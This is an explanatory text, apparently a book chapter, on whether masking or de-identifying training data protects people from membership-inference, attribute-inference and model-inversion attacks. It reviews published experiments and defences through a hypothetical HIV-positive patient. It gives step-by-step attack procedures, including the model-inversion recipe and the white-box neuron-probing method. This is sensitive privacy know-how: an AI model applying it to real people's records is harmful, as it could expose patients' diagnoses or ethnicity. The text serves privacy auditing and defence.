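The transformed values are roughly normally distributed. Suppose the shadow models without Ruth's row typically give the correct label a probability of 0.80, and those with her row 0.96. The averages of $\phi$ are then about 1.4 and 3.2, and suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 0.6. If the target gives 0.97, $\phi$ is about 3.5, which is roughly 400 times as likely for a model trained on her row as for one that was not. The attacker compares this ratio with the threshold. A version that needs less computation trains only models without her row and calculates how often such a model would reach 3.5, about once in 4,300 times in this example.

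An outside attacker has to set the threshold using the shadow models, because setting it on the target model would require already knowing who was in its training data.

### Why masking leaves a fingerprint

If the hospital deletes the name and patient number columns before training, the attacker deletes them from Ruth's row too and runs the test on the rest. Her birth date, postcode, medication and three admissions probably still form a combination no other row has, and the model may have fitted it closely. Scrubbing a note of several hundred words may change only a dozen or so of them, and the attacker can run a similar scrubber on the original note before scoring it. If the hospital used keyed pseudonyms or random surrogates, the attacker can't reproduce them exactly, but can fill the gap with any name and accept a slight mismatch.

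*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's past records also shifts a model's predictions for that patient's future records, even when the patient's health has changed. This suggests that models sometimes rely on features of the patient rather than the disease, and anonymising the data does not remove those features. The main risk discussed in the paper is that patients who contribute data could later get a wrong diagnosis. The finding also means that an attacker might succeed with a newer record of Ruth's than the one in the training data.

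Masking also complicates the definition of a member. If only exact matches counted, a hospital could change one word in every note before training and none of the original notes would be members. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) describes proposals to count close variants of a training text as members too. This is the sensible definition for masked data, because a masked note about a patient's visit is still a record of that visit.

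### A classifier trained on de-identified notes

In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tested a model trained on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a research database of US hospital records that contains no real names or other listed identifiers. The model estimates the probability that each of the 50 most frequent diagnosis and procedure codes applies to a summary. In their scenario, the attacker has obtained someone's original note, removes the same types of identifier and submits the result to the model. A second classifier then uses the 50 probabilities to predict whether the note was in the training data. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, worked best of the classifier types they tried.

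With 8,066 training notes of up to 4,000 tokens each, the attack had an AUC of 0.79 and an advantage of 0.47. Sarkar and colleagues repeated the attack with fewer and shorter notes. F1 in the table combines the precision and recall of the code predictions, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training notes | Maximum tokens per note | Model's F1 | Attack AUC | Attacker advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,066 | 4,000 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
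| 8,066 | 3,000 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 8,066 | 1,500 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6,050 | 4,000 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 6,050 | 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 6,050 | 1,500 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 4,033 | 4,000 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 4,033 | 3,000 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 4,033 | 1,500 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Shortening the notes weakened the attack but also made the model less accurate. With long notes, halving the number of notes reduced the attack's advantage from 0.47 to 0.38 and lowered F1 by only 0.01, but with the shortest notes it made little difference. Using fewer notes is not a reliable defence, because small training sets usually make memorisation worse. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) names small hospital cohorts as a source of risk for that reason.

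An outsider using the same kind of attack would probably do worse than these figures. Sarkar and colleagues used a Google software library that treats the target as its own shadow model. They trained the attack classifier on the target's outputs for some of the true members and non-members, then tested it on the others. A hospital can do this when it audits its own model, but an outsider has to use an imitation of the model. On the other hand, the attack applied the same standard to every note. A likelihood-ratio attack might find more leakage, because earlier research found that the standard shadow-model attack substantially underestimates it.

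The experiment had no raw notes for comparison, because MIMIC-III was already de-identified. It therefore shows that considerable leakage remains after masking, but not how much leakage the masking removed. The court-case experiment used both raw and scrubbed text, and scrubbing lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.82.

Sarkar and colleagues also tried replacing the notes with synthetic ones. Software extracted key phrases from each de-identified note, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, wrote a new patient description that used the phrases in their original order. The researchers trained the code classifier on 4,033 of these synthetic notes and attacked it with the real ones. Where the two versions of GPT-3.5 gave different results, the table shows the range.

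| Training data | Model's F1 | Attack AUC | Attacker advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes, up to 3,000 tokens | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Synthetic, 1,000 key phrases | 0.67–0.68 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.35 |
| Synthetic, 500 key phrases | 0.67 | 0.71–0.73 | 0.34 |
| Synthetic, 250 key phrases | 0.66 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.32–0.34 |

The classifier was not trained on the real notes, but the attack could still identify which of them the synthetic notes came from almost as well as before. The new wording gave little of the protection the researchers had hoped for, probably because the synthetic notes kept the clinical facts and their order. This is better evidence for the fingerprint than the first experiment provided, since GPT-3.5 changed far more of the text than a scrubber would. Until there is a better defence, Sarkar and colleagues advise against releasing a model with full access to its probabilities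 if membership in its training data is sensitive.

### A dispute about what the test measures

A year earlier, in *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails*, Vakili and Dalianis (2023) had attacked a language model trained on notes from the same database in which invented names replaced the patients' real ones. Their attack compares how probable a text is under this target model and under a reference model that was not trained on the notes. If the text is much more probable under the target model, the attack classifies it as a member of the training data.

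The researchers ran the attack twice on the training sentences that contained names, first with the names the model had trained on and then with different ones. The second set stood in for the original notes, whose real names the model had never seen. The AUC was 0.882 for the first set and 0.865 for the second. In both cases, 99% of the texts that the attack classified as members were members. A random sample of the training text had an AUC of 0.916, so the choice of sentences affected the AUC more than the change of names did.

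In this scenario the model can't leak a patient's real name, because there were none in its training data. Vakili and Dalianis expected a good privacy test to give such a model a better score, and concluded that this attack fails to detect the benefit of pseudonymising data. Sarkar and colleagues accept that conclusion but consider it irrelevant, because a membership test is supposed to detect whether a whole text was in the training data. To them, the same results show that pseudonyms don't protect membership. They also object that no realistic medical application would use only the sentences with names in them.

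The two conclusions are compatible because pseudonyms protect names, which an extraction test can show, but don't hide that a note was in the data. Ranking privacy methods by a membership score alone would wrongly make pseudonyms look worthless.

Vakili and Dalianis attacked only one model, so they did not compare training on real names with training on pseudonyms. They found that having the wrong names in the candidate text lowered the attack's AUC by 0.017. If a hospital replaces real names with surrogates, an attacker therefore hardly needs to know which surrogate replaced each name to test whether a record was in the training data.

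### Masking that did lower the score

Masking can reduce membership inference if it changes much more of each record than the identifiers. But an attack may also score lower because the attacker ignored the masking, or because the model overfits less, which a hospital could achieve without masking. Jebreel and Sánchez found that combining standard methods against overfitting, such as varying the training images and randomly switching off parts of the network during training, significantly weakened the LiRA attack. Starting from a pretrained model weakened it further, and accuracy improved.

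Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on 2,500 or 10,000 pictures, then used 100 shadow models to guess whether pictures had been in the training data. The attack was right for 80% to 90% of the pictures when the training data were clean, and for 50% to 65% when every training picture had Gaussian noise. The noise lowered the classifiers' accuracy by up to 5%. With 10,000 pictures, it cut the attack's true positive rate from 100% to 44% and its false positive rate from 31% to 26%, so the attacker's advantage, the difference between the two rates, fell from 0.69 to 0.18.

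This attacker did not adapt to the noise, but trained the shadow models on clean pictures and queried the target with clean pictures, although the target was trained only on noisy ones. An attacker who expected noise could train the shadow models on noisy pictures and learn how such models respond to the clean originals. Sarkar and colleagues successfully used the equivalent attack with synthetic notes. The classifiers also overfitted heavily, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the noise reducing overfitting.

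**Generalisation guided by the model.** Goldsteen and colleagues coarsen a table while preserving the information a particular model uses. They train the model on the raw data, then train a decision tree to imitate its predictions, with at least $k$ records in every leaf. They replace the quasi-identifiers of all records in a leaf with those of one real record near the middle of the group, and retrain the model on the result. In the readmission table, Ruth Okafor might end up with the same birth date, sex and postcode as 49 other patients for whom the model predicts a similar risk.

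They tested this on census data (Adult) and loan data (Loan), and compared it with differentially private training. Half the candidate records in the attack were in the training data, so random guessing would give an attack accuracy of 0.50.

| Data and model | Training data or method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | raw | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
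| | k = 50 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| | k = 100 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| | private, ε = 10 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| | private, ε = 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Adult, neural network | raw | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| | k = 25 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| | k = 50 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| | private, ε = 2.11 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Loan, random forest | raw | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| | k = 100 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
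| | private, ε = 10 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| | private, ε = 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Loan, neural network | raw | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| | k = 200 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| | private, ε = 3.1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The attacker already knew part of the training data, a stronger assumption than Zhang and colleagues made. On the census data, reduced overfitting could explain the whole gain, because the random forest's gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 15 points to between 2 and 4. It can't easily explain the random forest's result on the loan data, where the gap stayed at 8 points but the attack's accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51. That drop probably happened because generalisation removes some of the detail that distinguishes training records from others. A record from outside the training data gets the same masked values as a hundred training records in the same leaf.

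The evidence is still limited. The attack was so weak against neural networks trained on the raw data that there was little to prevent, and on the census data, preventing it lowered the network's test accuracy by at least 7 points. A few people could also be exposed even when the attack's average accuracy is low. One of them may be the person whose real values the method copies to everyone else in the group.

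Goldsteen and colleagues also tested attribute inference on a decision tree trained on nursery-school applications. The attacker tried to infer each family's social circumstances. Precision and recall are calculated for the value "problematic".

| Training data | Model's test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Attack precision | Attack recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| k = 100 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

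The attack became weaker while the model became more accurate, which suggests that the tree trained on the raw data had overfitted. Part of the gain may therefore have come from larger leaves or simpler data rather than from hiding personal information.

The method fails on wide tables where most rows are unique. On a dataset of shopping records with 600 features, even $k = 2$ cut the model's accuracy from 66% to 24%. A hospital table with hundreds of columns might have the same problem.

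**Suppressing features by explanation scores.** Gu and Chen (2024), in *Calibrating Practical Privacy Risks for Differentially Private Machine Learning*, choose what to remove with SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. They train one model for the real task, such as recognising facial expressions, and another to recognise the people in the pictures. Each feature $j$, here a pixel, then has a usefulness score $u_j$ and an identity score $s_j$. The method sets $m_j$ to 1 for pixels it keeps and 0 for pixels it suppresses, and solves

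$$\max_m \sum_j m_j u_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j m_j s_j < (1-\alpha)\sum_j s_j,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the identity signal to remove.

Gu and Chen's attacker did adapt to the masking, since they trained 1,000 shadow models on the masked pictures. They also scored the attack by its success on the most exposed picture instead of the average. But every privacy comparison also used DP-SGD, so the experiment doesn't show what suppression achieves alone. On 35,208 pictures of drivers, suppression allowed them to raise ε from 2.13 to 7.14 while the attack's success stayed at about 0.54, and accuracy rose from 57% to 64%. They report larger relative gains on three sets of face pictures, but each set contained only 80 to 210 pictures, leaving as few as 16 for testing.

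Suppressing the same number of pixels at random protected less, so the choice of pixels mattered, not just the number. This advantage disappeared on the driver pictures when Gu and Chen used LIME, another explanation tool, instead of SHAP. Reduced overfitting is a less obvious explanation here than in the other experiments, because all the models compared used DP-SGD and stopped training early. It is still possible, though, because a model trained on fewer pixels has less to memorise.

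### What a positive result is worth

An attacker who gets a positive result for Ruth Okafor also has to consider how likely she was to be in the data in the first place. If $\pi$ is the share of candidates who are members, the chance that a positive result is right is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. An advantage of 0.47, as in the attack on the hospital notes, could mean that the attack flags 60% of members and 13% of non-members.

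| Share of candidates who are members | Chance that a positive is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 4% |

If an insurer tests 10,000 customers of whom 100 were in the data, the attack flags 60 members and 1,287 other people. Most evaluations use half members and half non-members, as in the first row. The insurer can improve the odds with other information. For example, knowing that Ruth was a patient at this hospital in the right year narrows the candidates to a much smaller group with a higher share of members. The wrongly flagged customers may also suffer if the insurer treats them as HIV-positive.

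A stricter threshold also makes positives more reliable. An attack that flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members would flag 5 members and about 10 non-members among the 10,000 customers, so about a third of its positives would be correct. The AUC doesn't show whether an attack can achieve such rates. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026), which tests models trained on heart traces, reports one case with an AUC of 0.56 in which the attack identified no members at a 1% false positive rate, and another with an AUC of 0.75 in which it identified about two-thirds of them.

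Finding the exposed individuals reliably is harder. When Jebreel and Sánchez set thresholds from the shadow models, the false positive rates differed from the intended ones, and positives became much less reliable, especially when at most 10% of candidates were members. Repeating the training also considerably changed which people were flagged at very strict thresholds. A hospital that runs the test once and deletes the flagged patients therefore can't assume the rest are safe. Rankings of records by their likelihood ratios were more stable, except for the few at the very top. For routine monitoring, Jebreel and Sánchez suggest dividing the model's loss on test data by its loss on training data, since this ratio closely tracked LiRA's success and requires no attack.

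### Language models

Strong membership tests on large language models are rare because each shadow model takes a lot of compute to train. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 shadow models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, to run LiRA on models of GPT-2's design. When models were trained on each web text once, with a typical amount of data for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. It did not consistently rise with model size.

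Repetition made it easier to tell which texts were in the training data. The test had an AUC of 0.62 on a model trained once on a full dataset and 0.74 on one trained twice on half of it. Texts that came later in training also tended to be more exposed. Both findings suggest that fine-tuning is riskier than pretraining, because a hospital may repeat a few thousand notes several times at the end of a model's training.

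Tests on clinical language models have found little leakage so far. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) attacked a model fine-tuned on de-identified patient histories and found only limited leakage, but did not train any shadow models. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) found no clear separation between members and non-members, even when the attacker supplied 1,024 tokens of a patient's history. It adds that an attack would be far more worrying if it worked with much less information about the patient. These results are encouraging, but stronger attacks might reveal more.

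A low membership score also doesn't rule out extraction. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) sampled continuations from Pythia-6.9B, a language model with public training data, and used them to guess membership. The continuations added no significant information to what a simple classifier could infer from the documents' words alone. Yet the same kind of sampling reproduced the exact email address or phone number from 83 of 500 training documents, and did not produce it when the prompt came from a different document. Membership scores also don't help much in extraction attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) used them to pick the true continuation from a set of candidates. Most did about as well as the model's ordinary probabilities, and the best gave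 only marginal gains.

Some high scores in the literature come from badly chosen test data. *CheckMIABench* (2026) describes a benchmark called WikiMIA that uses old Wikipedia articles as members and new ones as non-members. A classifier can separate these by their vocabulary, and Maricato's classifier reached an AUC of 0.97 without using a language model. A hospital would make the same mistake if it used last year's notes as members and this year's as non-members, because drugs, templates and staff change.

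Masking can also skew this test. If the hospital masks the training notes but not the comparison notes, the [NAME] tokens alone distinguish the two groups. The hospital should set aside a random group of patients for comparison before training and mask their notes with the same software. It should also keep all of a patient's notes in the same group. Doctors often paste text from one note into the next, so a comparison note could otherwise be a near-copy of a training note.

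## Testing whether the masked attribute can still be inferred

If the hospital deletes the HIV column before training, Ruth Okafor's other columns may still reveal her diagnosis. Reports of such inferences often mix up three questions, each of which needs its own comparison:

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Can someone guess the attribute from the remaining data? | a classifier trained on the remaining columns, against always guessing the most common value |
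| Does the model improve the guess? | an attacker who has the model, against one who has the same data but no model |
| Does it improve the guess more for people in the training data? | the attack on people in the training data, against the same attack on similar people outside it |

The third comparison shows whether withdrawing Ruth's row would protect her, and the second whether keeping the model secret would.

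### A worked example

Suppose a sensitive attribute has two equally common values. The label matches the attribute for 80% of people, and another feature, such as a medication, matches the attribute for 90%. The two kinds of mismatch are independent. A model given the attribute can predict the label with 80% accuracy. Adding the medication doesn't improve accuracy, because it is related to the label only through the attribute.

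Now delete the attribute. The model has to predict the label from the medication, and it is right when the two both match the attribute or both fail to:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

The model's accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, but anyone who knows a person's medication can still guess the masked attribute correctly 90% of the time. If they also know the label and it agrees with the medication, the guess is right 97% of the time (0.72 / 0.74).

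Deleting the medication column as well would reduce the model's accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, but it would not stop an attacker who knows the medication from another source. Real tables also contain many weak proxies that are informative in combination, so removing the strongest one may not help much. In text, the surrounding words act as proxies, and language models use them to infer unstated facts from masked notes.

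Real data show the same pattern. For *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?*, a 2026 security conference paper, Kabir, Sultana and colleagues trained models with and without one sensitive column. The models predicted income from census records, or whether a hospital patient had one of the ten most common operations. The last column of the table shows how often an attacker without the model correctly guessed the attribute from the other data, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

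| Dataset | Sensitive column | Model accuracy with it | Model accuracy without it | Attribute guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census, 2019 | marital status | 79.4% | 78.5% | 65.8% |
| US census, 1994 (Adult) | marital status | 84.5% | 82.0% | 66.3% |
| Texas hospitals | sex | 80.5% | 76.6% | 69.0% |

### How model inversion works on a table

Suppose instead that the hospital keeps the HIV column and lets outsiders query the readmission model. An attacker knows the rest of Ruth Okafor's row, including the fact that she was readmitted. Researchers call the following attack model inversion, because it works backwards from the model's output to one of its inputs:

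1. Query the model with Ruth's row and HIV status "positive", then again with "negative".
2. Compare each prediction with what really happened.
3. If only one of the two values gives the right prediction, choose that value.
4. If both give the right prediction, choose the one with the higher confidence.
5. If both give the wrong prediction, choose the one with the lower confidence.

When a service returns only a label, the attacker trains a classifier on the people for whom step 3 gave an answer, then uses it to guess the attribute for everyone else.

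A better attack also considers how likely each value was in the first place. For a candidate value $t$, known columns $v$ and label $y$,

$$\Pr(t \mid v, y) \propto \Pr(t \mid v)\,\Pr(y \mid v, t).$$

The first factor is imputation, which doesn't require the model, and the second comes from the model. In the worked example, an attacker who relied only on the model would guess that the attribute equals the label and would be right 80% of the time, compared with 90% using the medication alone. Combining the two doesn't change any of the guesses made from the medication alone, because when medication and label disagree, the value indicated by the medication is still more likely (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 versus 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08).

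These model inversion attacks work only if the model takes the attribute as an input. Deleting the HIV column before training blocks them because it leaves the attacker no field to vary. An attacker can still guess a patient's HIV status if the record lists dolutegravir, a drug used to treat HIV.

### What the model adds to a good guess

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans tested how much a model's answers improve an attacker's guesses over imputation. They trained a neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 operations a patient had. The attacker tried to infer which patients were Hispanic, and about 28% were. Always guessing "not Hispanic" was right 72% of the time, and so was imputation. Three attacks that used the model's answers without imputation were right between 58% and 64% of the time. Combining the model's answers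 with imputation gave 74%, two points more than imputation alone.

Average accuracy can hide a serious risk to a minority, so the researchers also had the attacker pick the 100 patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the training data. The table shows the share of picks that were right. The columns show how many complete records of other patients the attacker had to learn the general pattern from.

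| Attacker | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box access alone | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Black-box access and imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box access alone | 49% | 52% | 47% |
| White-box access and imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Attackers with only black-box access did no better than picking at random. White-box access helped an attacker with 5,000 records only a little, but it helped one with 50 records a lot. It also helped somewhat when the attacker's records came from an unrepresentative group. With 5,000 records from small hospitals, where fewer patients are Hispanic, imputation was right for 44% of picks and the white-box attack for 49%.

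The white-box attack uses the outputs of the network's neurons, its internal units. The attacker takes patients whose ethnicity is known, sets the ethnicity field to "Hispanic" for all of them and runs their records through the model. Some neurons respond more strongly to the patients who really are Hispanic. Since the field has the same value for everyone, the difference must come from the other columns. The attacker then ranks the target patients by the output of the ten neurons most strongly correlated with ethnicity.

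In effect, training had combined the other columns into a proxy for ethnicity, and the attacker only had to find it. The same attack might therefore work on a model trained without the ethnicity column. Jayaraman and Evans did not test this because they kept the column in, so a hospital that deletes a column and then publishes the model file should run the test itself.

The white-box attack's advantage over imputation may be somewhat overstated. On census data, where the attacker looked for Asian people, imputation was right for 55% of picks with 50 records but only 25% with 500. More data should not make a good method worse, so the neural network used for imputation was probably a poor choice for small samples. Still, the white-box attack was right for 82% of picks with 500 records, so imputation would have to improve a great deal to match it.

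White-box access also exposed some people whom imputation would have missed. With 5,000 records, about 76 of the 10,000 Texas patients were unlikely to be Hispanic according to imputation but very likely to be Hispanic according to the white-box attack. About 39 of them were Hispanic, and publishing the model could harm these patients the most.

Removing the 39 exposed patients from the training data and retraining the model did not stop the attack, which still exposed about 23 of them and newly exposed about 11 others. Differentially private training at $\varepsilon = 1$ did not weaken the attack either, although it cut the model's accuracy from 46% to 30%. The attack relies on a link between ethnicity and other columns across thousands of records. Against the differentially private model, 49% of the white-box attack's picks were correct among training patients and 48% among other patients.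 Differential privacy makes similar rates likely anyway, so the retraining experiment is better evidence that the attack doesn't depend on a patient's own record.

### Whose attribute the attacker guesses correctly

Kabir and colleagues ran model inversion attacks on the models that kept the sensitive column. The attack that used confidence scores inferred the attribute correctly for 66% to 70% of people and the label-only version for 70% to 71%, compared with 66% to 69% for imputation. Access to the model improved accuracy by about four percentage points at most. Even this probably overstates the advantage, because they sampled records in two of the three datasets to create a correlation of 0.4 or -0.4 between attribute and label, which helps model inversion, and because their imputation attacker had to learn from a somewhat different population.

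Whether an attack succeeded depended mainly on a person's neighbours, meaning people in the data with the same label and similar values in the other columns. Kabir and colleagues predicted that an attack would succeed whenever the person's attribute value was more common among the neighbours than in the whole dataset. This rule doesn't use the model, but it correctly predicted the outcome for 88% to 97% of people under the confidence attack and 98% to 99% under the label-only attack.

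To test whether neighbours were the cause, the researchers picked 100 people at random, changed each person's neighbours to an equal mix of married and single people, and trained a new model each time. The two attacks then succeeded for 51 and 49 of the 100, about as often as random guessing would. Ruth Okafor is therefore at risk if HIV is more common among patients who resemble her than in the hospital as a whole, while an HIV-positive patient who resembles mostly HIV-negative ones is safer. We would also expect this if the attacks are mostly imputation.

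Their defence trains models on subsets that balance exposed and unexposed people, then takes a majority vote. On the 2019 census data, it cut the label-only attack's accuracy from 70% to 35%. Because the attribute is yes-or-no, an attacker who reverses every guess is right 65% of the time, so 35% is no safer than 50%. Kabir and colleagues point out that 65% is still slightly below the accuracy of imputation, so the model no longer gives the attacker an advantage.

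However, the defended models were less accurate on all three datasets (76.4%, 79.1% and 76.1%) than models trained with the column deleted. A hospital that can delete the column would get a more accurate model and block these attacks completely. The defence makes more sense when the model has to take the attribute as an input.

### People inside and outside the training data

A statistical office may want to publish a model so that outsiders can check it. *When Machine Learning Models Leak* (Slokom, de Wolf and Larson, 2022) studies a model, trained on records from 2013, that predicts whether a Dutch resident will move house within two years. It tests whether an attacker can infer gender, age and income for three groups: people in the training data as they were in 2013, the same people as they were in 2015, and people who first appeared in the 2015 data. The table shows the results for gender,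 where guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Target records | Attacker without the model | Attacker with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training records from 2013 | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Same people in 2015 | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| New people in 2015 | 52.7% | 52.7% |

Slokom and colleagues concluded that the attack was somewhat less successful on people outside the training data. The attacker without the model also did worse on these people, by about the same amount, so the difference comes from the data rather than the model. This is perhaps because most of them were newcomers to the country, whose records may follow different patterns.

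They then trained the model on synthetic data. To make this data, they used software that learned the patterns in the 2013 table and generated rows one column at a time, basing each value on the columns already filled in. The attack worked just as well as before. This result is limited evidence about synthetic data as a defence, because the original model had barely helped the attacker.

Their second study, *Exploring Privacy-Preserving Techniques on Synthetic Data*, gives synthetic data a fairer test. They attacked a random forest using model inversion. The strongest attacker also knew how common each attribute value was and how often the model was right on its training data. The table shows this attacker's precision.

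| Model's training data | Target records | Gender | Age group | Income group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model, only the frequency of each value | training records | 50% | 12% | 20% |
| Original | training records | 76% | 68% | 69% |
| Original | same people in 2015 | 46% | 2% | 25% |
| Original | new people in 2015 | 52% | 11% | 15% |
| Synthetic | training records | 52% | 5% | 35% |
| Synthetic, with swapping | training records | 45% | 9% | 8% |
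| Synthetic, with randomised categories | training records | 48% | 3% | 16% |

Here the model leaked far more about its training records. Two years later, the same people were about as safe as people outside the training data, apart from a small leak of income. Synthetic data removed the leak for gender and age, but not entirely for income. Either swapping the sensitive values between synthetic rows or randomising them, as in randomised response, removed the rest.

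Neither swapping nor randomised categories lowered the model's F1 score much. Averaged over movers and non-movers, the score was 0.595 on the original data, 0.588 with swapping and 0.594 with randomised categories. On other versions of the data, including synthetic data with differential privacy, the model did no better than always predicting that people will stay where they are.

The figures of 68% to 76% need some caution. A second attack that follows almost the same rule was right only 52% of the time for gender, 13% for age and 21% for income on the same records. The study reports precision without recall, so the high figures may rest on a small share of the guesses. If they are reliable, the likely cause is overfitting, to which random forests are prone. Synthetic rows help against overfitting because the model never trains on anyone's real record. Goldsteen and colleagues probably saw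 a similar effect when generalisation weakened attribute inference against their decision tree.

### Training a network to hide an attribute

Sometimes a sensitive attribute has no column of its own to delete. Yang and Ardakanian (2025) note in *CLOAK* that a phone's motion readings can reveal the owner's age and state of health, even though the readings include neither. Learned obfuscation deals with this by transforming the whole record. Developers mostly design it for data that people send to an online service, but a hospital could transform its training table the same way.

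Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, describe the usual method, which trains three networks together. The obfuscator $f$ transforms each record, the predictor $h$ tries to predict the label from the result, and the adversary $a$ tries to predict the sensitive attribute:

$$\min_{f,h}\,\max_{a}\;\; L_{\text{label}}\big(h(f(X))\big) - \lambda\, L_{\text{attribute}}\big(a(f(X))\big).$$

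$L$ is the prediction loss. The adversary learns to lower its own loss, while the obfuscator learns to raise the adversary's loss and lower the predictor's. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to hiding the attribute.

Zhao and colleagues proved that hiding an attribute has a price if it is correlated with the label. Let $d$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label's distributions in the two groups, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Let adv be the best possible attacker's advantage. If adv is at most $d^2$, the model's error rates in the two groups satisfy

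$$\text{err}_0 + \text{err}_1 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d - \sqrt{\text{adv}}\right)^2.$$

In the worked example, the label is "yes" for 80% of one group and 20% of the other, so $d$ is about 0.53. If the attribute is perfectly hidden, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.14, and average accuracy can't exceed 93%.

The true limit is lower because, when the transformed records reveal nothing about the attribute, the model must predict "yes" equally often in both groups, say at rate $r$. It is then wrong for at least $|0.8 - r|$ of one group and $|r - 0.2|$ of the other. These add up to at least 0.6, so average accuracy is at most 70%. Reaching 70% requires other features that are informative about the label. The worked example has none, so hiding the attribute perfectly reduces the model's accuracy to 50%. If noise lowers the medication's match with the attribute from 90% to $q$ (but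 not below 50%), the model's accuracy is $0.2 + 0.6q$, so it falls by 6 points for each 10-point drop in the attacker's accuracy.

The loss in predictive performance depends on the task. If readmission is equally common among patients with and without HIV, $d$ is 0 and the theorem doesn't rule out hiding HIV status without any loss.

Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods of hiding a sensitive attribute in census records and photographs of faces, and none hid it perfectly while keeping full accuracy. Adversarial training gave the best trade-offs. The differentially private methods add noise without regard to which attribute needs hiding, so, unsurprisingly, they tended to add either so much that it ruined the predictions or too little to hide the attribute.

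### Attackers the defence was not trained against

Like a text rewriter, an obfuscator trained this way may defeat only its own adversary. Zhao and colleagues also proved a minimum error for every attacker who sees only the transformed data:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong guess}) \ge \frac{H}{2\log_2(6/H)},$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains after obfuscation, measured in bits. The bound is loose. For a perfectly hidden yes-or-no attribute, $H$ is 1 and the formula guarantees only a 19% error rate, although the true rate would be 50%. A bigger problem is that nobody can measure $H$ directly. In their experiments they used the loss of the best adversary they had trained. A stronger adversary would have a lower loss, so the calculated minimum may be too high.

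*PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed how much this can matter with a "probing attack", in which the attacker runs records with known attributes through the finished obfuscator and trains a new classifier on the outputs. The paper tested the attack on six obfuscators for phone motion data that were meant to hide a person's gender and identity while preserving their activity, such as walking. The table gives a score that rises with a classifier's accuracy, so it should be low for gender and identity and high for activity.

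| Method | Gender: defender's adversary | Gender: new attacker | Identity: defender's adversary | Identity: new attacker | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV | 14.2 | 62.9 | 7.3 | 37.3 | 86.9 |
| GAP | 0.0 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| MSDA | 0.0 | 65.4 | 5.9 | 46.6 | 93.0 |
| BDQ | 18.2 | 56.0 | 5.8 | 30.8 | 90.5 |
| PPDAR | 0.2 | 65.7 | 0.9 | 49.8 | 93.7 |
| MaSS | 1.3 | 65.1 | 1.2 | 49.8 | 93.8 |

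GAP appeared to hide the attribute perfectly when tested against its own adversary, but it leaked about as much as the other obfuscators to a new one. The new adversary only had to be able to run the obfuscator, and needed no clever method or knowledge of its internals. The obfuscators had evidently disguised the information from one classifier without removing it.

*PASS* itself does without an adversary. It replaces each record with a real record from a fixed set, chosen at random with probabilities that a neural network learns. For a record $x$ and a possible substitute $x'$,

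$$\Pr(x' \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(f(x),\, g(x'))}{0.01}\right),$$

where $f$ and $g$ turn the two records into lists of numbers and the cosine measures their similarity. Training favours substitutes that share the useful attributes of the original but reveal little about the private ones. If men's and women's records lead to the same substitutes equally often, even a new attacker can't recover gender from them. Chen and colleagues compare this to randomised response for whole records, and report that it works on faces, motion data and voice recordings.

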